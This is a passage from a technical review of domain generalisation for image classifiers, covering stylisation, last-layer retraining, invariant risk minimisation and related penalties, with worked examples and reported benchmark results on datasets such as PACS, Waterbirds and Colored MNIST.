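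The source of the style also mattered. With sketches held out, accuracy was 79.6% using only cartoon styles, 74.5% using only art styles and 74.0% using only photograph styles. With art held out, photographs were the best single source at 83.3%, followed by sketches at 79.8% and cartoons at 78.2%. Styles may have helped most when they were closest to the held-out domain. If so, restyling works partly by making the training pictures look more like the test pictures, and partly by making texture less reliable. The outside paintings complicate this explanation, because they look little like sketches but worked almost as well as cartoons. Their variety may have made up for the difference.

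Restyling every picture instead of a few lowered average accuracy on PACS from 84.6% to 81.3%, and accuracy on cartoons from 78.8% to 72.1%. Texture and colour therefore seem to carry useful information in some held-out styles, and a network that ignored them completely would probably be less accurate there.

In the cue-conflict test, restyling greatly increased the network's preference for shape, but its features still contained almost all the information about texture. Somavarapu and colleagues suggest that the final layer may have learned to ignore that information. This explanation is tentative because their test had at most 45 images per class, and a network can retain information about texture without having used it much in the first place.

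## Whether the failure lies in the features or the final layer

When a network relies on a shortcut, its learned features may not capture the stable feature at all, or they may capture it but the final layer gives the shortcut more weight. The difference matters because improving the features means retraining most of the network, perhaps on other data, whereas fitting a new final layer can take just minutes. The restyling experiments on PACS are weak evidence that the final layer plays a part.

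### Refitting the final layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the final layer and leaving everything else alone. Their procedure, last-layer retraining, has four steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training data.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest of the network.
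3. Collect a small labelled set with equally many pictures from every group, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
4. Run these pictures through the frozen network and fit a new final layer to their features by logistic regression.

Suppose the frozen network has one feature that identifies the bird correctly 90% of the time and another that detects the background, which agrees with the label in 95% of training pictures. Both equal +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird", and their errors are independent. Logistic regression weights each feature by the logarithm of its odds of matching the label, which is ln 9 = 2.2 for the bird and ln 19 = 2.9 for the background. A waterbird on land then scores 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, so the network classifies it as a landbird. If the final layer is retrained on the balanced set, where the background agrees with the label half the time, the background's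 weight becomes ln 1 = 0. The same picture now scores 2.2, and the network classifies it correctly using the same features.

On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, refitting the final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful cue on data like the training set. On the celebrity hair-colour task, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

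Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the original networks, without refitting anything, on birds against a plain grey background. One network had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another, trained without counterexamples, scored 38.4% and 94.0%. Both results on grey backgrounds were close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on such pictures, so both networks could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight when classifying ordinary pictures.

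*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used refitting to examine group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Before refitting, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. Group DRO's advantage therefore seems to come almost entirely from a better final layer. Across the paper's six datasets, no specialised method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had refitted final layers.

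### Splitting the error on a new domain

Waterbirds has a known shortcut and labelled groups. In domain generalisation, the held-out domain can differ in many ways at once, so Galstyan and colleagues divide the error there into four parts. They start from four error rates:

- A is the network's error on new data from the training domains.
- B is the error on the held-out domain after fitting a final layer to that domain alone.
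- C is the error on the held-out domain after fitting one final layer to all the domains together.
- D is the original network's error on the held-out domain.

Calculating B and C requires labels from the held-out domain. The researchers fit the new layers on part of the data and measure the errors on the rest. The table applies the method to invented error rates of 5%, 12%, 20% and 45%.

| Part of the error | Calculation | Example | What a large value suggests |
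|---|---|---|---|
| Training-set underfitting | A | 5 points | The network never learned the training task well |
| Test-set inseparability | B − A | 7 points | The features don't separate the classes in the new domain |
| Training-test misalignment | C − B | 8 points | The features separate the classes, but differently in each domain |
| Classifier non-invariance | D − C | 25 points | A final layer that works everywhere exists, but training didn't find it |

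The four parts add up to D. In this example, more than half of the error comes from the final layer.

Galstyan and colleagues applied the method to two datasets, neither of them PACS or OfficeHome. One was a modified Colored MNIST in which every domain had its own colour for each digit. Most training methods had errors above 80% on unseen domains. Underfitting and inseparability were close to zero, so almost all of the error came from misalignment and the final layer.

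That doesn't show that the networks had learned shape. Within each domain the colour identified the digit, so a final layer fitted to one domain could have used colour alone. The same problem would affect the standard Colored MNIST, where a final layer fitted to the reversed domain could learn the reversed link between colour and label. Kirichenko and colleagues' balanced set avoids this because the shortcut doesn't help predict the label there.

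The other dataset was Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from five hospitals. For the networks that did well, inseparability was the largest part of the error on new hospitals, so a new final layer would have helped less. Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network that had learned from ImageNet without labels and trained only a final layer on the slides. Its error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch with ERM. They suggest that training on the slides can make features worse for new hospitals. But the frozen network also had a different design and had learned from ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the features on the slides.

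The estimates can also be wrong. At the validation hospital, the final layer fitted to all domains had an error of 12.3%, compared with 9.7% for one fitted without that hospital's data. This would make the last part of the error negative, which should not happen if the fitting found the best layer.

### Refitting with labels from the test domain

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, measured something close to C on PACS, OfficeHome and other datasets from DomainBed. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on all domains except one and froze its features. They fitted a final layer to labelled images from every domain, including the held-out one, and tested it on other images from that domain. They call this "cheating" because a real user would not have labels from the held-out domain. For comparison, they trained the whole network on all the domains.

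The new final layer beat the best existing results by around 10 to 15 points, though the gain must have been smaller on PACS photographs, where ordinary training already scored 96.7%. The new layer usually did about as well as the network trained on all the domains, but it was about five points behind on a few.

With ResNet-50's 2,048 features and OfficeHome's 65 classes, the final layer has about 133,000 weights, so it might do well with almost any features. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked this by refitting the final layer of a pretrained network that had not been trained on the other domains, and the results were not reliably good. Using fewer features narrowed the gap between refitting and ordinary training but did not close it. The network therefore seems to have learned something useful about the held-out domain from training on the others.

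Finding that information without labels from the held-out domain is much harder. Rosenfeld and colleagues' method, DARE, rescales each training domain's features to have equal spread and no correlation with one another. It then fits one final layer to all the training domains, constrained so that the average picture in each domain favours no class. For the held-out domain, it uses the average of the training domains' rescalings. The table compares DARE with an ordinary final layer on the same frozen features.

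| Dataset | Held-out domain | Ordinary final layer | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photo | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| | Art painting | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| | Cartoon | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| | Sketch | 74.9% | 76.7% |
| | Average | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| OfficeHome | Real-world | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| | Product | 74.6% | 77.5% |
| | Art | 61.4% | 64.7% |
| | Clip art | 52.1% | 55.4% |
| | Average | 66.0% | 69.2% |

DARE gained one point on PACS and about three on OfficeHome, far less than refitting with test labels did. Refitting with test labels therefore shows how much usable information the features contain, but it cannot be used to classify pictures from an unlabelled domain.

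### How much of this comes from pretraining

Most of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the dataset in question. Kirichenko and colleagues separated these two stages. The table shows worst-group accuracy, and the "after" columns in every row give the results with the final layer refitted.

| Data used to train the features | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after |
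|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, a network that had never trained on the dataset reached 88.7%, while one trained only on Waterbirds reached 53.9%, barely better than guessing. The success of refitting on Waterbirds is therefore mostly evidence about ImageNet pretraining. The celebrity results are better evidence that ERM itself learns the stable feature, since the network reached 85.0% without pretraining, though the dataset's far larger size probably helped.

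Izmailov and colleagues found an even clearer case with ConvNeXt, a more modern CNN pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. After its final layer was refitted, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 94% if the network had not first been trained on the dataset and 94.3% if it had. The larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features.

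They also compared 78 networks on each of these two datasets. Worst-group accuracy after refitting rose almost linearly with in-distribution accuracy, and CNNs and vision transformers followed the same pattern. Worst-group accuracy before refitting was a poorer measure of feature quality. On the celebrity photographs, for example, removing weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest afterwards.

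### When the features are not good enough

Kirichenko and colleagues reused Shah and colleagues' images, each of which joins a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Networks trained on these images had ignored the photograph. When 1% or 5% of the images were counterexamples, in which the digit did not match the usual vehicle, a network with a refitted final layer recognised the vehicles almost as well as one trained without the digits. It did much worse when there were no counterexamples.

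As a control, the researchers trained a network only to tell 0s from 1s, then refitted its final layer for other tasks. It reached 92.5% on telling 7s from 9s but only 61.4% on telling cars from trucks. The network trained on vehicle pairs without counterexamples did about as well as this control, so it had probably learned very little about vehicles. The control also shows that a successful refit on digits is weak evidence that a network had learned about those particular digits, because features learned for one pair of digits work well on another.

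That applies to their results on a five-class Colored MNIST without added label flips. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6% when colour predicted the class in 95% of training images, and from 0% to 77.3% when colour predicted it in all of them.

The original two-class task may be harder to repair, because a quarter of its labels disagree with shape. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, studied how such noise affects the features, using a two-layer linear network. Let c² be the variance of the noise between the stable feature and the label, and s² the variance of the noise in the shortcut. The predictor with the lowest training error gives the stable feature this share of the weight:

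share = s² ÷ (c² + s²)

The stable feature's share is 80% if it has a quarter of the shortcut's noise, but only 33% if it has twice the shortcut's noise. In the second case, a network with few features mixes a little of the stable feature with a lot of the shortcut. Refitting has to scale up this mixture to recover the stable feature, which also scales up the shortcut's noise.

When c is smaller than s, Ye and colleagues prove that the error after long training and refitting is at most 1 + c²/s² times the lowest possible error. In the 80% case, that is an excess of at most 25%. When c is larger than s, some excess error always remains, and it can be large if the shortcut has very little noise. In their experiments on joined pictures with a pretrained network, ERM training likewise improved the refitted accuracy when the stable feature had less noise than the shortcut, and reduced it when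 the stable feature had more.

Waterbirds is a favourable case, with no noise in the bird labels and 5% noise in the backgrounds. The original Colored MNIST is unfavourable, since colour agrees with its training labels more often than shape does. Medical images with unreliable labels may also be unfavourable.

Other theoretical papers disagree about how much of the stable feature a network learns. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) proves, for a simplified network, that ERM learns the stable and spurious features at once, although the stronger one dominates. In the two-layer CNN of *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), the stable feature barely grows from its starting value. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model also suppresses the stable feature when counterexamples are very rare. They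 point out that last-layer retraining still lacks a theoretical justification.

The learned features can also contain the stable feature in a form that a final layer cannot separate from the shortcut. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this on digits joined to photographs. They recorded how much the network's output changed when they swapped the photograph, and again when they swapped the digit. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total change in an ERM network and 81.6% after refitting. In a network trained on data where the digit was uninformative, the photograph accounted for 95.6%, so refitting closed a little less than half of the gap between the ERM network and this one.

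Chew and Wang trace the problem to average pooling, a step before the final layer that averages each feature over the whole picture. A feature might respond to the digit at the top and the photograph at the bottom, and averaging merges the two responses into one number. They replaced the average with a layer that learns which locations to use, and trained it on the same balanced data. The photograph's share rose to 95.2%. Learned pooling should help less when the two cues are in the same place, as an animal's outline and the texture of its coat are.

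Texture bias seems to lie largely in the features. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted only the final layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on stylised ImageNet, which raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the same images gave 81.4%, so refitting achieved only about a fifth of the increase. Refitting came closer to full training on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. When both methods used ordinary and stylised images together, refitting raised accuracy from 23.8% to 27.2%, and training the whole network gave 27.6%.

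### The need for balanced data

Refitting the final layer requires pictures in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label, and somebody usually has to label the groups to find them. Reusing training data works less well than using new pictures. On the celebrity photographs, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 80.7% with a balanced part of the training set and 88.3% with new pictures. The network had probably memorised some of the rare training examples, so the features it computed for them didn't represent new examples well.

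Some earlier studies reported gains even when the refitting data were as unbalanced as the training data, which would have made group labels unnecessary. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement over ERM when the refitting and training sets had the same group balance, but large improvements when the refitting set was better balanced. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the better-balanced data, not from refitting itself.

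Hill and colleagues also found that methods without group labels can indirectly improve the balance between groups. Blond men make up about 1% of the celebrity training pictures, and blond people about 15%. Giving the two hair-colour classes equal weight raises the share of blond men to about 3% without gender labels. This works only when the rare group belongs to the rarer class.

### Interpreting a refit

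If refitting the final layer on balanced data brings worst-group accuracy close to that of a network trained without the shortcut, the features are good enough and there is little reason to retrain them. Refitting the final layer of the pretrained network, before any other training on the dataset, can show whether those features came from pretraining. The result applies only to shortcuts that are balanced in the new data. For example, if the data are balanced between land and water backgrounds but most of the waterbirds were photographed in bright light, the new final layer can still use brightness.

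A refit that doesn't help is harder to interpret, because the final layer may already have been good, as in Izmailov and colleagues' best group DRO models, which refitting did not improve. They also found that refitting often didn't help on the chest X-rays with drains, and suggest that those networks already weighted their features correctly. Inaccurate labels for the images without drains could be another reason, since they limit both the refit and the score that measures it.

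A network trained on data without the shortcut can help separate these explanations. If it also scores poorly on the same test pictures, the task or the labels probably limit accuracy. If it scores much better, and refitting the final layer on more balanced pictures doesn't close the gap, the problem is probably in the features and the earlier layers need retraining.

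## Training methods that look for features stable across domains

Methods that look for features stable across domains need only a record of which domain each training image came from, whereas collecting balanced images to refit the final layer usually requires knowing what the shortcut is. Most of these methods add a penalty to the ordinary loss when some quantity differs between domains, in the hope that the network will lower the penalty by ignoring shortcuts. They differ mainly in which quantity they compare.

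### A coefficient that stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares the best final layer for each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues derived it from their three-variable example, in which Y is X₁ plus noise and X₂ is Y plus noise with a variance of 1. Let σ² be the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y, and suppose it is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Least-squares regression then gives these coefficients:

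| Inputs | Domain with σ² = 10 | Domain with σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient in both domains. X₁ is also the only input that causes Y, so this regression still works if someone changes X₂.

Simpler approaches don't find this rule. Training on the pooled domains puts most of the weight on X₂. Minimising the error in the worst domain doesn't help either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the domains' errors, and every such average favours X₂ here. Concentrating on the worst group works better on Waterbirds because some of the groups there contradict the shortcut, whereas in this example X₂ is an excellent predictor in both training domains.

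### From a condition to a penalty

Write R_e for the average loss in domain e, φ for the part of the network that computes features, and w for the final layer. IRM is then a problem with two levels:

minimise R₁(w ∘ φ) + R₂(w ∘ φ) + … over w and φ,

provided that, in every domain e, no other final layer would give a lower R_e on the same features.

The sum favours accurate predictions. The condition allows only features for which the same final layer is optimal in every training domain. A network that outputs zero for every picture can also meet the condition, and only the sum penalises it.

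Solving this directly would mean refitting a final layer for every domain each time φ changes. The practical version, IRMv1, instead fixes the final layer as multiplication by 1 and lets φ produce the score itself:

minimise the sum over domains of R_e(φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × φ) at w = 1)²

The first term is the ordinary loss. The slope in the second term measures how quickly a domain's loss would change if every score were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. The slope is zero when the scores are the right size for that domain. The penalty weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the ordinary loss.

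In the regression example, the slope for the score X₁ is zero in both domains. For a score of c × X₂, the slope is zero at c = 0.952 in one domain and c = 0.976 in the other, so no useful value of c avoids the penalty in both domains.

Arjovsky and colleagues also considered penalising the distance between the fixed final layer and the best final layer for each domain. In their example, that penalty jumps where the network stops using X₂, while the squared slope changes smoothly. The jump makes that point hard to reach by gradient descent.

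### The penalty on Colored MNIST

Consider a rule that uses only colour and gives red digits a score of a and green digits a score of −a. A score of a means a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). If colour is right with probability p, the slope in that domain is

a × (confidence − p)

This is zero when the confidence equals p, so the best score is a = ln(p/(1−p)). For a rule that uses only colour, the best score is ln 9 = 2.20 in the training domain where colour is right 90% of the time and ln 4 = 1.39 in the one where it is right 80% of the time, so no single score is best in both. A rule that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every domain, so its best score is ln 3 = 1.10 in both training domains, and the penalty at that score is zero.

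The table compares the two rules using a colour score of 1.65, which keeps colour ahead of shape up to the highest penalty weight.

| | Shape only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two losses | 1.125 | 0.846 |
| Slope in the 90% domain | 0 | −0.101 |
| Slope in the 80% domain | 0 | 0.064 |
| Sum of squared slopes | 0 | 0.0143 |

The IRMv1 objective is 0.846 + 0.0143λ for the pure colour rule and 1.125 for the shape rule, which has no penalty. The colour rule therefore has the lower objective until λ reaches about 19.5.

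Networks can also combine shape and colour. The rule that best fits the pooled data uses both, and it has a lower total of loss and penalty than a rule that uses only shape until λ reaches about 62. At any finite λ, the rule with the lowest total still uses a little colour, because a tiny weight on colour lowers the loss in proportion to the weight but raises the penalty only in proportion to the weight's square.

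### The original results

Researchers use far larger weights than these. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reran the experiment with a weight of 91,257, and *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) gives the original setting as one million. Ahuja and colleagues tried weights from 10,000 to 100,000. All three apply the large weight only after the first part of training, which usually lasts 190 steps.

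The delay gives the network time to learn something useful first. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the results, found that too heavy a penalty most often led the network to give every picture the same score, leaving accuracy stuck at 50%. This happens because a constant score of zero has no penalty. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) suggests that a period of ordinary training could replace these delicate schedules.

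Arjovsky and colleagues reported these accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Training domains | Reversed domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

IRM was almost 50 points more accurate than ERM in the reversed domain and came within about six points of the greyscale network, even though its training did not specify that colour was the spurious feature. It was still about four points less accurate in the reversed domain than in training, so it probably still relied somewhat on colour.

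The comparison also favours IRM, because the researchers chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the reversed domain but chose ERM's arbitrarily. ERM would probably have failed even with better settings, since it scored no more than 28.0% on this task in the other experiments described earlier.

### How many domains IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that if the relations are linear, a solution found in enough sufficiently different training domains holds in all domains. With d inputs and a representation that keeps r independent combinations of them, their theorem requires at least d − r + d/r training domains. For ten inputs, that is 7 domains if r is 5 and 19 if r is 1. They call the result pessimistic because two or three domains were enough in their experiments.

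Colored MNIST may need only two training domains because it has a single shortcut. Suppose a dataset instead has two shortcuts, A and B, each equal to the label times some strength, plus noise. A has strength 1 and B has strength 3 in one domain, and both have strength 2 in the other. Each shortcut's strength changes, but their sum has strength 4 in both domains, so IRM would not rule it out. A third domain would show that the sum is unstable only if it changed the total, as strengths of 3 and 3 would but 0 and 4 would not.

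Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, give a general condition for shortcuts of this kind. Apart from rare coincidences, the domains are enough if the differences between them cover every possible combination of shortcuts, which takes at least one more domain than there are shortcut features. PACS and OfficeHome have three training domains in each round, so the condition could cover at most two shortcuts. Fewer domains can be enough if the shortcuts vary in a simpler way, but the condition doesn't guarantee it.

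### Shortcuts that avoid the penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues couldn't extend their theorem to nonlinear networks, and later work found that such networks can satisfy IRM without finding a stable feature. This can happen, for example, when the domains overlap too little. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that IRM's guarantee covers only feature values that occur in more than one domain. If photographs and sketches produce completely different features, a flexible classifier can use a separate rule for each and still be the best possible in both.

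*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) summarises an example of this problem from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), an earlier paper by the team that developed DARE. In the example, the training domains barely overlap, so a network can in effect memorise them. Such a network nearly optimises the IRMv1 objective and performs almost as well as true IRM in training, but does no better than ERM on distant domains.

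The penalty also fails when a network memorises its training examples. If the network fits every label almost perfectly, the loss in each domain is near zero and so is its slope, whichever features the network used. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) shows that IRM then reduces to ERM. It also reports that IRM methods performed much worse when the network was slightly larger or had less training data. This is a serious problem for photo classifiers, which are usually large enough to memorise their training sets.

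Kamath and colleagues found a different failure that occurs even with unlimited data and plenty of overlap. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, and used labels of +1 and −1 with a squared-error loss. Shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every domain, while colour does so 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. In the table, a positive score means the model follows shape, and IRMv1's penalty weight is unlimited.

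| Method | Score when shape and colour agree | Score when they conflict | Training losses | Loss when colour is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, yet its penalty is zero. When the features agree, the best scores in the two training domains are 0.95 and 0.93, so IRMv1's score of 0.96 is slightly too high in both. When they conflict, the best scores are 0.38 and 0.50, so its score of 0.29 is too low in both. The penalty depends on a slope averaged over all the pictures in a domain, and the two errors cancel exactly in that average. This rule would fail under true IRM because the final layer could correct each score separately, whereas the IRMv1 penalty only tests the effect of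 multiplying all scores by the same number.

Adding training domains does not help if colour predicts the label correctly more than 72% of the time in each. But all three rules follow shape when shape and colour conflict, so they are right 90% of the time in every domain, and the failure affects the classifier's confidence rather than its accuracy.

Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on images with these proportions. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same loss in the reversed domain, so IRMv1 did better than the theory predicts. On the original Colored MNIST, where this failure doesn't arise, IRMv1 had a clearly lower loss than ERM.

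Raising the penalty weight λ doesn't always help. With a finite number of pictures, even a stable feature has slightly different accuracy in each domain. When Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of shape and colour by half a percentage point or less across three domains, the only rule with an IRMv1 penalty of zero was one that gave every picture a score of zero. A very large λ therefore needs a lot of data.

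### Equal losses and equal gradient variances

Risk extrapolation (V-REx) penalises differences in loss between training domains. With two domains, it adds λ × (R₁ − R₂)² to the ordinary loss, where R₁ and R₂ are the losses in each domain. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule with a score of 1.65 has a loss of 0.341 in one training domain and 0.506 in the other, while the shape rule has a loss of 0.562 in both, so V-REx penalises only the colour rule.

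Equal losses are a poor goal when one domain is noisier than another. In the regression example, predicting Y from X₁ gives an average squared error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so V-REx would penalise the stable rule. The same could happen if one hospital's labels were less accurate than another's. IRM avoids this problem because noise changes the size of the error but not the best coefficient.

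Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, compare gradients instead. Their method works as follows:

1. For each training picture, calculate the gradient of its loss, which shows how that picture alone would change each weight.
2. Within each domain, calculate the variance of these gradients for every weight.
3. Add a penalty for how far each domain's variances are from the average over all domains.

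With v_e for the list of variances in domain e, v for their average and E for the number of domains, the penalty is

λ × (1/E) × the sum over domains of ‖v_e − v‖²

Images that a network gets confidently wrong produce large gradients, so a network that uses colour has more large gradients in the domain where colour is less reliable. For the final layer's constant term, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. Its variance under the colour rule is 0.094 in the 90% domain and 0.162 in the 80% domain, but under the shape rule it is 0.188 in both. Ramé and colleagues prove that the constant term's part of the Fishr penalty compares the domains' mean squared errors. Fishr therefore includes a version of V-REx's penalty, and it probably has the same weakness when some domains are noisier than others.

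Storing a separate gradient for every image takes a lot of memory, so for large networks the penalty covers only the final layer. On PACS, this added 2.7% to the training time of a ResNet-50.

The methods were tested on the original Colored MNIST, using settings chosen for IRM. Each network was also tested on greyscale copies of the test images.

| Method | Training domains | Reversed domain | Greyscale test images |
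|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, final layer only | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, earlier layers only | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

The greyscale results show that the ERM network had learned shape. It scored 71.0% without colour, which means it sorted about 92% of the digits correctly, but it relied more on colour than on shape when both were present. The IRM network sorted only about 82% correctly. Its large penalty seems to have reduced both its reliance on colour and its ability to recognise digits.

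The network with the highest score in the reversed domain, 73.8%, probably achieved it partly by using colour backwards, since it did best where colour was reversed and worst where colour was normal. A network that ignored colour would score about the same in all three columns. Fishr on all weights is closer to this, with three scores within two points of each other.

Some later methods combine these penalties. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) uses both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties and adjusts their weights during training. On Colored MNIST, this method produced better solutions than an extensive search over fixed weights.

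### Matching feature distributions

An older approach, borrowed from domain adaptation, makes the distribution of features similar across domains. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second network to predict a picture's domain from its features, and trains the feature layers to make that prediction fail. CORAL (correlation alignment) instead penalises the squared difference between the domains' covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

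These methods remove differences in style without using the label, so they can miss a shortcut. In Colored MNIST, about half the digits are red in every domain, so colour has the same distribution throughout and only its relation to the label changes.

CORAL's penalty can even lead a network to keep the wrong feature. If shape and colour are each coded as +1 for "high" and −1 for "low", each has a variance of about 1 in both training domains, but their covariance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 in one and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 in the other. A network that keeps both features has a penalty of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, while one that keeps only colour has none. Keeping only shape also avoids the penalty, but keeping only colour gives a lower training loss. A strong enough penalty could therefore push the network to drop shape. Real networks have many more features, so the example shows only that the penalty does not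 inherently favour shape.

Matching feature distributions across domains also causes errors when class proportions differ between domains. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which half the pictures in one domain are positive, compared with 90% in another. If the features have the same distribution in both, the classifier must label the same share of pictures positive in both. A classifier that is perfect in the first domain would then call half the pictures in the second positive. They put its accuracy there at no more than 20%, but this seems to be a mistake. In every 100 pictures, it could get 50 of the 90 positives and all 10 negatives right, which makes the limit 60%. Ordinary training would still do far better, since only the class shares differ between the domains.

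Conditional versions match the features separately within each class. This could work on Colored MNIST, because the mix of digits within each class is the same in every domain while the mix of colours differs. But if most of the "high" digits were 5s in one domain and 7s in another, conditional matching would penalise features that distinguish a 5 from a 7, even if the relation between digit and label were the same in both domains. IRM would not penalise those features, because it compares how features relate to labels, not how common they are.

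### When a stable feature can be found

A network that can ignore the shortcut may still do better by using it. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, prove that a rule based on a stable feature has the lowest worst-case error if every domain has a counterpart in which the rest of the picture adds no information. In their example of a photograph of a dog on grass, a studio could recreate the wind and lighting in front of a green screen, and the background would then reveal nothing about the animal. If the classifier will be used only on animals in their natural habitats, no such counterpart exists and the background remains useful.

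Zhou and colleagues studied how much data and computation it takes to find stable features when they exist. Their main theorem describes data in which an exhaustive search can find the stable feature from a reasonable number of examples, but no fast algorithm can. The theorem relies on an unproven assumption that a certain kind of search problem is hard, and the data were constructed as a worst case.

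The theorem is also less about shortcuts than the paper's title suggests. In the construction, the shortcut is a single number that is easy to identify by comparing domains. The hard part is finding the feature that predicts the label, and by assumption this would be just as hard without the shortcut.

Their results on data are more useful in practice. They assume linear relations, normally distributed features and shortcuts equal to the label times a strength, plus noise. Let d be the number of features, k the number of stable ones, E the number of domains, and γ a measure of how much the shortcuts differ between domains. If the domains differ along every combination of shortcuts, the number of examples needed from each domain is proportional to

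k × (d − k) ÷ (E × γ²)

Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. Doubling the number of domains halves the number needed from each, so the total stays the same. If the shortcut strengths are identical in every domain, no amount of data is enough.

Zhou and colleagues also list four conditions under which faster methods can work:

- The stable features involve only a few of the inputs.
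- A matrix that compares the domains clearly separates stable from shortcut features.
- The shortcuts' correlations with the label, or similar simple statistics, visibly change between domains.
- Stable and shortcut features are uncorrelated within each domain.

They suggest that Colored MNIST roughly meets the third condition, while the subtler shifts in datasets like those in DomainBed may not meet the last three.

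The networks in their Colored MNIST experiment had these accuracies when the link between colour and label changed. The "colour suppressed" network was trained on the coloured images with an extra objective that discouraged it from using colour.

| Method | 500 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Colour suppressed | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
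| ERM | 69.0% | 90.0% |

These scores aren't comparable with the original ones. A greyscale network could not reach 93% if a quarter of the labels were flipped, so this version must have much cleaner labels. That probably explains why ERM does so well here. IRM's lead is only three points with 500 images and one point with 2,000, which is about the same as the variation between runs.

Zhou and colleagues also varied γ, which in this experiment was the difference between the training domains in how often colour disagrees with the label. The next table shows worst-group accuracy with 2,000 images.

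| Method | No difference between domains | Difference of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54% | 76% |
| IRM | 61% | 84% |

IRM was already seven points ahead when the domains were identical and comparing them could reveal nothing. Its lead grew by only one point when the domains were diverse, so something else must explain most of the lead, perhaps the choice of settings. The paper nonetheless takes the improvement as evidence that diverse domains help IRM find the stable feature.

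ERM's 22-point gain probably comes from pooling, because disagreement rates that differ by 0.8 nearly cancel out in the combined data. Collecting more varied domains therefore helped both methods much more than switching from ERM to IRM did.

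## DomainBed and the choice of hyperparameters

Training methods are hard to compare because one can beat another just by having its hyperparameters tuned more carefully. Arjovsky and colleagues, for example, tuned IRM more carefully than ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz complain that some papers on domain generalisation don't say how they chose their hyperparameters, so the test data may have influenced the choice. They built DomainBed to give every method the same data, networks and amount of tuning.

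### What the study did

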